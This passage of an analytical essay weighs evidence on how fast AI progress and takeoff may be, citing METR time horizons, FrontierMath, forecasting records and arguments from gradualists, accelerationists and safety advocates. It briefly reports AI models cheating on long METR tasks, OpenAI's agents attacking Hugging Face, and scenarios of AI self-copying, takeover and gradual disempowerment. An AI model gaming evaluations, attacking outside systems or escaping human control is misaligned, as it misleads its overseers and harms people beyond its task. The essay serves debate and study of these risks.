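| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 alone | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's update, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

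The doubling time roughly halved, so Verdon's "one big exponential" understates the pace of progress in these years. The last step in the table may be noise, though. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit to all the models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. The table's 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within that interval.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* gave a reason to expect growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from what works, but they can no longer expand it so quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute. Growth had not returned to a slower pace by late November 2026.

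Recent progress has surprised even close observers. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model, released two and a half months earlier. That is about as close to a leap between successive models as anything on record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative. But she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

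#### How far to trust the measure

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

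The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For AIs, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take people 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed that easier range by early 2025, so it cannot explain the fast growth since then.

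Cheating inflates the longest time horizons. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The measure also mostly covers work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

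*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that charts like METR's exaggerate AI progress. It uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate how long a task models can complete 80% of the time in everyday work. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for Google. The gap widened between June and October 2026.

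This supports the gradualists, since it suggests AI becomes useful at messy work much more slowly than it improves on tests. But earlier in November, according to Newsroom America, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Both findings could be true, because an AI that handles only short tasks can still save a lot of time by doing thousands of them.

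### When a steady rise looks sudden

Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, rose much more abruptly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. METR's horizon grew perhaps 10- to 15-fold over the same fourteen months, with no break in the trend.

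Test scores can jump like this while the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps and earns marks only if the final answer is right, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Model | Mistakes per step | Score on single steps | Score on 20-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | less than 0.01% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 1% |
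| 3 | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 78% |

The pace of improvement is the same in every row, but tests of single steps show shrinking gains, which might lead someone to conclude that AI progress has stalled. Tests of whole problems show almost no gain for two generations and then a large one.

People argued over this for years under the name of "emergent" abilities. In 2021 Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well language models predict a standard collection of text. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that the trend was useless for the questions people cared about, because nobody could have told from the scores at what point a model would stop being a toy. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to point to a smooth trend when nobody knew how it related to the abilities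 that mattered. Christiano replied that he would also predict gradual change in other measures Yudkowsky might pick, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if larger models have them and small ones don't. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing scoring and smoothed out with partial credit. The table shows the same effect. The jumps can still be dangerous, though. If breaking into a power grid takes 20 correct steps, the last column is the relevant measure of how dangerous a model is.

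*General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that no measure can settle how big a step AI has taken. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but no AI test has a unit like that. A higher score usually means a better model but never shows how much better. In the paper's example, an AI that made scientific breakthroughs even occasionally would transform the world, and one that made them more often would add comparatively little.

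Mathematicians saw an example of this in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI published a solution, found by some 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI. A solution to a famous problem gets almost no credit if one step is false, so years of improvement in mathematical reasoning were nearly invisible until the first successes.

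The size of a step in AI progress is hard to measure, so elapsed time is a better guide. FrontierMath's hardest problems went from almost untouched to almost all solved in fourteen months. If each attempt to fix a fault takes four months, that period allows three attempts. This pace is gradual compared with a foom, but not very gradual compared with the pace at which governments work.

### Output and jobs

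Very little of this progress shows in the economy as a whole. Since early 2025, METR's time horizon has grown almost 50-fold, while world output has grown by about 5%, far below the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling.

Jobs have changed slowly too. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that the world's call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. That is a loss of about 2% a year in workplaces that are among the easiest to automate with a chatbot, though it ended more than a decade of growth. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) lists 300 million jobs "at risk" among the observable harms, but that is an estimate of how many jobs AI could affect, not how many people have lost one.

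AI companies' sales have grown much faster. Lifland and Kokotajlo put OpenAI's revenue at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. Forecasters in one survey underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. But $20 billion is only around 0.02% of world output.

Gradualists can say that the figures are flat because new technology takes time to spread, as Davidson expected, but the figures fit Yudkowsky's view equally well.

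### How people read the same years

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known argument that progress had been gradual. He posted on X that the "doomer" prediction of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. In that prediction, the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the top models scored about the same, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising.

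Sacks was right that no company had run away with the lead, and that is still true. This is evidence against the foom that Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which one project outgrows the world, but it is weaker evidence about pace, because three companies could enter a sudden takeoff together. Greenblatt looked at pace that same month. He had thought progress in 2025 might be fast enough to give models an eight-hour time horizon by then, but he found no very large jumps, and progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Models passed eight hours about half a year later. Sacks's remark about self-improvement has held up least well, since AI now does a growing share of the work of building AI.

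In a paper dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi, a professor at the University of Tunis, wrote that nobody had seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. He found no AI that had kept improving itself for more than a cycle or two, and no bend in the curve of progress. He credited people with every major new design between 2023 and 2025.

His two charts don't support this as well as they seem to. He calculated the first chart's smooth line from the growth of training compute and a known formula linking compute to performance, so it would have stayed smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself. The second chart shows annual spending on AI rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on a multiple-choice test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But models were already close to full marks on MMLU, like the later models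 in the single-step column above, and METR's doubling time was getting shorter in those same years.

He treated AI's lack of original research ideas as a sign that the explosion wasn't coming, but by July 2026 an OpenAI model had found a better way to train small language models, and other people then copied the method. He was right, though, that AI had not yet improved itself without people, and Anthropic still said so in June 2026.

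#### Checking "AI 2027"

The most detailed prediction of a sudden takeoff is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an AI company fully automates its programming and reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. The scenario also gives figures for earlier years, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues could check their predictions against what happened.

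Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 on the measures they could quantify was about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July 2026 they raised this figure to about 75%. Progress on some measures was much slower. They had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their $18 billion forecast. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

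In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo again moved his forecast earlier, changing his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he now thought models would need a horizon of about one year rather than three. Forecasters have a lot of freedom when they can change both the required horizon and the expected rate of progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that it was unclear what horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation, and they began using other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

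"AI 2027" therefore predicted faster progress than occurred, by a quarter to a third on its countable predictions and by much more on everyday work. Naam found that it implied task lengths over 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google. Most other people expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd found that things they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

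#### "A multi-year timescale"

On 29 May 2026, in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The "Off Switch" Debate*, the safety advocate Liron Shapira conceded that he had expected a "snap" by then. He had imagined AI finding out how intelligence works, escaping the limits of the human brain and racing ahead within hours. He still thought something like this was happening, but "on a multi-year timescale". He believed Yudkowsky, if forced to guess, would also have said that a rapid foom would have started already.

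Shapira said the timing had never been the main point. He compared AI to a boat that people are pushing into the water, which will float no matter when it gets there. He also claimed that AI does seem to be fooming if you look at a few years instead of a few hours.

He was right to admit the surprise, but his new use of "foom" concedes a lot. A foom that takes years has the warning signs and weaker systems that the original idea ruled out, and Christiano had predicted something very like it. However, Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. The evidence so far counts strongly against a takeoff of hours starting from the AI of the early 2020s, but it is much weaker evidence about a takeoff of a year or two starting from the AI of 2026.

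### Scoring the older forecasts

Forecasters' past records might show whose view of the future to trust. Yudkowsky and Hanson's debate, including its follow-ups, ran from 2008 to 2013. About fifteen years after it began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* looked for predictions in it that could be checked against events. The table shows the clearer ones.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
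|---|---|---|---|
| Will Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, lead to intelligent machines? | No | It is promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will one project's improvements help other projects? | Hardly | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Does powerful AI need enormous computing power? | No, a 2008 desktop might do | Largely yes | Hanson |

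The post gave Hanson a slight lead overall, and the questions he won matter more for takeoff speed. If anyone could run a human-level mind on a desktop computer, a project in a basement could outgrow the world overnight. But if AI needs vast numbers of chips, and improvements spread from one company to the next, runaway growth in a single place is much harder.

Readers disputed some of the scoring. The post also credited Hanson with predicting that AIs would easily share what they had learned, but one reader objected that two language models can hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's output. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was clearly right that AI might come soon and that one general design could do many things, while Hanson was right about the importance of compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell to the world. That assessment has held up well.

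#### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one prediction to disagree on. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the odds they gave in November 2021 that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad by then.

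In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, all but the sixth and hardest, which was just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the pupils, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

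Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result should double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Christiano had said in advance that a gold might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Doubling the odds from 30% gives 46%, close to his estimate. He had also said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and didn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

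Christiano had warned that the bet would be weak evidence of whether progress is smooth in fields where companies invest heavily, because few people were then working on AI that proves theorems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) also cautions against concluding much from the results, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any it had solved.

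Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued for months about whether AI would progress gradually or suddenly, and on the one question they managed to test, it progressed much faster than either had thought likely. Soon after Christiano posted their odds, a prediction market on the question stood at 58%, until a trader who thought this much too high bet it down to 40%.

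## Can someone expect AGI soon and deny a fast takeoff?

Many people who worry little about AI expect AGI within a few years, or think it has already arrived, but still expect the world to change slowly. These expectations are hard to reconcile, for a reason the mathematician I. J. Good gave in 1965. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

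AGI only has to match people, but Good's argument still applies:

1. AGI can do all the intellectual work people do, including AI research.
2. A company with AGI can run millions of copies of it.
3. Millions of extra researchers make AI improve much faster.
4. Much better AI soon changes the world outside the company.

Someone who expects AGI soon and a gradual takeoff has to reject at least one of these claims or explain why takeoff would be gradual even if they are all true.

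### An AGI that can't do the research

The easiest way to expect AGI soon and deny a fast takeoff is to use a weaker definition of "AGI". In a footnote to her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version in mind. This makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. Suppose an investor expects "AGI" in 2027, meaning a very good office assistant. She doesn't expect AI that can do all intellectual work until 2045, and she expects superintelligence six months after that. Her takeoff lasts more than eighteen years if measured from 2027, but six months if measured from 2045. She has a long timeline for the stronger kind of AI and expects a sudden takeoff once it arrives, so she has less in common with the gradualists than she thinks.

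Another footnote explains why this combination of views is rarer than it sounds. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI that fully automates science to take longer to arrive. If scarce chips and slow experiments would hold back AGI's research, they are already holding back the human researchers trying to build AGI.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus avoids the problem by using the strict meaning throughout. He lists ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counts at most two that current AI can do. He doesn't expect superintelligence this decade, so he doesn't have to reconcile a short timeline with denying a fast takeoff.

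### When research stays slow

Someone can also mean AGI in the full sense and argue that AI research depends on things that extra thinking can't speed up, such as chips or the length of training runs. *Beliefs and position mid 2026*, a LessWrong post, takes this view while still expressing worry about AI. It argues that language models generate text about 100 times as fast as a person, but acquire deep new skills only when developers train and release another model, which takes weeks or months. AI could therefore take over all the work of training its successors and still improve too slowly for a takeoff. Ord makes a similar point about generation times.

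By November 2026 there was evidence against the strongest form of this view. METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had progressed twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous year and a half, and attributed almost all of the speedup to AI's help with research. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

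The bottlenecks are still real. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI's help with research doesn't bring a company more chips or data, so research must have sped up by far more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. If half of earlier progress came from adding chips and half from research, research would have to go three times as fast to double the total. The chip bottleneck reduced the gain, but overall progress still doubled. Anyone who expects this bottleneck to prevent a fast takeoff now has to argue that it will limit progress more than it has so far.

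Christiano, the best-known advocate of the gradual view, no longer expects the bottlenecks to delay takeoff for long. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. If that happened and world output then doubled in a year, takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's 2018 measure, because output would not first have doubled over four years.

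### When use spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), make the fullest case that powerful AI need not transform the world quickly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and separate three processes that run at different speeds: researchers invent methods, companies build products from them, and people and institutions learn to use the products. In slides on the paper, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals who write simple apps with AI as early adopters. He and Kapoor expect use in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what AI can do, because of regulation and because organisations change slowly.

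One of Narayanan's examples, quoted by the publisher O'Reilly, is the slow uptake of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. About a year after the first ones came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using one on a given day. This shows that people can ignore a better tool that is one click away. But a company can change its default model in an afternoon, and a hospital can't change how it treats patients that quickly, so the slowness of hospitals is better evidence for his view.

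The argument works well against the claim that AGI would remake the economy overnight. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a stronger case, arguing that society could become unrecognisable at great speed only if the entire economy were improving itself with people out of the way, and that too much "remains tethered to human time" for that.

However, an AI company's engineers can use a new model for research on the day they finish training it, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion inside the company. Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come from ordinary use, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though it hadn't adopted them.

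It is also unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI soon while denying a fast takeoff. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI that chief executives could trust with most of their big decisions. The post argues that such a system would have to think about as generally as a person, which sounds more like AGI than a normal technology. Such AI would also weaken the case for slow adoption, since firms are slow to adopt technology partly because their managers take a long time to make decisions. *AI is not normal technology*, on LessWrong, grants that tests exaggerate how useful models are and that adoption is slow in risky fields, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's paper understates how much AI could change human life.

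### One smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman accepted nearly all of the argument for a fast takeoff and still called the result gentle. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that scientists were already using AI to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and they did. He thought that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next. But he believed that living through this would be "impressive but manageable", because progress always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, and "it's one smooth curve."

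He was right that steady exponential growth looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on the curve. But this is true at any growth rate, so the curve's shape doesn't show whether the pace is manageable.

The essay gives a better guide to pace when Altman considers whether AI could do ten years' worth of research in a year, or in a month. If finding and fixing a fault takes four months, AI would do about three years' worth of research during each repair at the slower speed, and forty years' worth at the faster one.

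Altman's optimism rests on people's ability to adapt to "almost anything". He notes that they soon stopped being amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph and began to wonder when it would write a novel. That is good evidence about how people get used to products, but weak evidence about faults that someone must find and repair. Altman seems to accept this, since his plan for superintelligence is to solve the alignment problem first and then make the technology cheap and widely available. Two readers thought the essay was too reassuring. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when the default was that it wouldn't be. Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, read it as partly an attempt to persuade, starting with the title.

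Altman has since used the word "singularity" loosely enough to cover almost any forecast. In 2025 he said the world was "past the event horizon". In July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." In December, he said humanity was only on the eve of it. Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives who talk this way has defined the term.

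*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the a16z podcast in December that the next generation of models, given enough computing power, might invent things that had been impossible, perhaps even space elevators or nanobots. According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" in the same interview, but was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people and wanted limits on its speed. He therefore expects both the rewards and the dangers to come quickly, which is a consistent position.

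### Bottlenecks that delay only the danger

A less consistent speaker promises the rewards of superintelligence within a few years, but brings up slow experiments and cautious institutions only when somebody mentions the risks. Suppose a cancer drug and an engineered virus each need two years of laboratory work that no AI can shorten. Anyone who expects the drug by 2030 can't call the virus impossible before 2050 because laboratory work is slow.

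Bottlenecks often delay the rewards more than the dangers. After the laboratory work, a new drug still needs clinical trials, a regulator's approval, a factory and doctors who will prescribe it, while a harmful virus needs none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent here, because they expect slow adoption to hold back AI's benefits as well as its harms. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect AI that develops as a normal technology to cause the same kinds of problems as earlier technologies, such as inequality.

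Accelerationists have two fair replies. First, some rewards, such as better software and new mathematics, need no laboratory and could arrive long before anyone can build a nanobot, though cyberattacks need no laboratory either. Second, Barnett's argument about the lives lost to a pause doesn't depend on cures coming soon. If a pause moves the cure for ageing from 2080 to 2090, a decade's worth of people die who would otherwise have lived, just as they would if it moved the cure from 2035 to 2045.

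#### Verdon

Verdon told Fridman that an AI would need costly experiments or simulations before it could build nanobots. In the same interview, he called the benefits of merging with AI "unimaginable right now" and spoke of settling other planets. Those benefits would also require very good control of matter, so the need for experiments should delay them too. Neither Verdon nor Fridman discussed whether it would.

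Verdon, however, gave no date for the benefits or for AGI, a term he dislikes because it treats human intelligence as the standard. He has also been sceptical about a technology he wanted. He left quantum computing partly because its timelines had begun to remind him of nuclear fusion, and he thought it needed another 10 to 15 years. The interview doesn't provide enough evidence to conclude that he uses bottlenecks selectively.

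It does show a different double standard. Verdon refused to estimate the chance of disaster because the future is too chaotic to predict, yet he said the laws of physics made the future "better and grander statistically". He would answer that physics favours growth whatever the details, but a civilisation can use more energy every year without being any better for the people in it.

#### Hotz

Hotz's views are easier to reconcile because he expects a gradual takeoff but doesn't expect AGI soon. In 2023 he told Yudkowsky that superintelligence wouldn't arrive within ten years.

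But two of his remarks don't fit together. He assumed slow growth when he put the danger from resource-hungry AIs about a thousand years away, and fast growth when he welcomed an economy that doubles every two years. He may not have meant to contradict himself, since he gave the thousand-year figure in answer to a question in a live debate. He also opened his post about the debate with the caveat "totally me spitballing", though he was referring to what he took to be the crux. Two remarks a day apart are poor evidence that he appeals to bottlenecks whenever risk comes up.

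### Accelerationists who want it fast

Some critics describe e/acc as wanting a fast takeoff and looking forward to a future populated mostly by machines. If they are right, e/acc's case can't depend on the belief that AI will develop gradually.

Verdon doubts that a fast takeoff will happen, so the description fits him badly on that point. His views on machines are closer to it. He told Fridman that humanity "may dilute ourselves" as AI workers multiply, and that e/acc values the growth of life and consciousness in a way "not just centered on humanity". He thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI, so he wasn't hoping for machines to replace them. But someone who went further, and cared about the growth of intelligence whether or not it was human, would lose little if machines displaced people within a week, so evidence about takeoff speed would give that person no reason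 to slow down.

Altman came closest to publicly welcoming a rapid takeoff. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, he said of the singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life," and predicted that it would be "hugely positive". But he was welcoming fast progress rather than a sudden jump. His 2025 essay ended with the hope that AI would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence.

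A person who wants humanity to survive can also have a reason to prefer a sudden takeoff. Hotz reminded Leahy that nuclear weapons could destroy the world at any minute. Suppose such dangers have a 0.2% chance of ending civilisation each year, and superintelligence would remove them. A six-month takeoff would then remove them three and a half years sooner than a four-year takeoff, which lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. But in the correction model, it also cuts the chance of fixing a fault from 93% to 20%. The shorter takeoff therefore lowers the total risk only if a fault left unfixed has less than about a 1% chance of killing everyone. Some accelerationists do think the risk is that low, so a sudden takeoff could be better by their estimates.

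Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing*, defines the singularity as economic growth so fast that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. He accepts both the evidence that AI is improving itself and the evidence that bottlenecks stand in its way. He wants growth and writes for "pro-growth" readers, so he has little motive to exaggerate the bottlenecks.

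*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", treats gradual progress as something to choose. Someone who reasons this way wants AI companies to set a steady pace because it gets them further, whether or not a sudden takeoff is possible.

### Safety advocates who expected a foom

Safety advocates who once feared AI because they expected it to leap ahead within hours, but who now describe a takeoff lasting years, should likewise explain why they are still as afraid.

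In the correction model, the answer depends on whether faults become visible in time to correct them. A safety advocate who thinks most do should become much less worried after changing their takeoff forecast from months to years, but one who thinks the fatal fault will almost certainly stay hidden has no reason to worry less.

Yudkowsky held the second view early, so he didn't invent it to explain away a slow decade. He wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years, and he told Hotz in 2023 that foom wasn't a crux.

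Shapira's case is less clear. In May 2026 he conceded that he had expected a "snap" by then, but added that timing had never been the main point. If so, the years-long takeoff he now describes should barely change his estimate of the danger. But two months earlier, when a caller pressed him on why AI was dangerous, he had argued that nothing would stop an AI from copying and improving itself. Whether anything could stop it depends partly on how long people have to try, so his argument seems to depend partly on speed. He could reply that an AI loose on the internet would be just as hard to remove after three years as after three hours, but neither conversation covered this.

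*Beliefs and position mid 2026* avoids the problem by separating the two claims. It argues that today's language models are unlikely to cause a takeoff, even if they automate AI research, and that superintelligence is still a danger, but one whose timing is harder to predict. On that view, a slow takeoff isn't reassuring, because a better learning method could end it in any year.

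## Is takeoff speed really the main disagreement?

Many safety advocates have stopped expecting a takeoff within hours and are still afraid, so speed can't explain the whole dispute, though it could still explain most of it. One test is whether accelerationists would want companies to slow down if they became convinced that superintelligence would follow AGI within six months, and whether safety advocates would drop their demands if they became convinced that it would take thirty years. Few people have answered these questions directly, so the evidence comes from remarks in debates, from people who combine one side's view of speed with the other side's policy, and from a study that asked people to forecast the danger assuming AI progress had suddenly sped up.

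### People whose policy depends on speed

Takeoff speed most clearly affects the arguments of people who oppose a slowdown. Belrose opposes a pause partly because she thinks it could cause a sudden takeoff. If she came to expect one with or without a pause, that argument would be much weaker. Barnett and his colleagues' case for learning from failures would fail if AI became unstoppable almost at once.

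Hotz came close to saying "if it goes that fast, stop" when he told Yudkowsky that timing tells you when to shut AI down. But he told Leahy it would take a very large amount of computing power to scare him, and a very sudden takeoff could be over before anyone reached that amount.

Many supporters of open-source AI would also accept rules for a dangerous future system, but they think today's systems aren't dangerous enough to need them and that the proposed rules would mainly protect the largest companies. A gradual takeoff would give them time to decide which rules they want and when, but in a sudden one they might be persuaded only after rules had stopped being useful.

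Among safety advocates, Cotra is the best example, since most of her worries fade if progress stays near today's pace.

The correction model suggests who else's preferred policy should depend on takeoff speed. Suppose someone would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In a 6-month takeoff, an extra year raises the chance of fixing a fault by 39 percentage points, so the delay is worth it to them if an unfixed fault has more than about a 2.6% chance of killing everyone. In a 48-month takeoff, the extra year adds only 3.4 points, so that chance would have to be above about 30%.

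A person who puts it at 10% should therefore support the delay if takeoff is sudden and oppose it if takeoff is gradual. A person at 1% should oppose the delay in both cases, and a person at 60% should support it in both. Takeoff speed therefore matters to this decision for people with intermediate estimates, but most of the best-known people in the dispute have higher or lower ones.

### Gradual takeoff, same fear

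Christiano has never found his own gradual view very reassuring. In his 2018 essay he wrote that a gradual takeoff would give people some time to experiment and politicians some time to respond, but that it would last only a few years, and people could easily act too late if they hadn't prepared. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Later that year, in an essay on companies' safety policies, he wrote that a long, enforced global pause would greatly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it. Since the world wasn't united, he supported commitments by companies to stop when their safety measures fall behind.

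A reader of the 2018 essay pointed out that a gradual takeoff may be worse in one respect. In a sudden takeoff, the first powerful AI faces only human rivals. If it is safe, it needs only enough ability to stop anyone from building an unsafe one. In a gradual takeoff, several powerful AIs exist at once and some are probably unsafe, so the safe ones have to compete while accepting limits that the unsafe ones ignore. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier.

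Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues went further in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argued that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI leaping ahead, and without any AI plotting to take power. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
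2. AI gradually does more of this work, and does it more cheaply.
3. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them.
4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape laws, and those laws can make the companies harder to control.

Suppose a government raises 60% of its money by taxing wages. Over twenty years, as machines take over the work, that share falls to 10%, and taxes on a few AI companies make up the difference. Each year's budget looks sensible. By the end, the government depends on those companies much as some states depend on oil, and it can ignore its citizens.

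The correction model depends on somebody noticing a fault and fixing it, but here no single system has a fault, because each AI does what its owner asked. A company that went back to human workers would lose customers to its rivals, so it could see the problem clearly and still keep using AI. Extra time helps only if people can agree to act together.

Citizens could tax the owners of AI and share the money while they still have the power to do so, and a slower takeoff would give them longer to organise. AIs loyal to ordinary people could also warn and represent them. Speed therefore still matters to this argument, but only relative to how fast politics can respond, and politics could be too slow even if the change takes decades.

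Hotz has a related fear that could come true at any takeoff speed. He told Yudkowsky that his real worry about AI was that it would give people everything they had ever wanted.

### Reasons to accelerate at any speed

Hotz and Verdon fear tyranny in general, but some accelerationists on the American right fear their political opponents in particular. They consider a rogue AI very unlikely, but think it quite likely that those opponents will gain control of the AI industry and use it to stay in power. They would accept a higher risk of rogue AI to make that outcome less likely.

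Accepting a higher risk of rogue AI in order to lower the risk of permanent political control can be coherent. Suppose someone puts the chance of a rogue AI at 1% and the chance of permanent political control at 40%, and considers them equally bad. If acceleration doubles the first and halves the second, the total falls from 41% to 22%. If this person then learns that takeoff will be sudden and raises the chance of a rogue AI to 10%, acceleration still lowers the total, from 50% to 40%. Evidence about speed would change the policy only if it raised their estimate of the chance of a rogue AI above 20%, twenty times the original figure.

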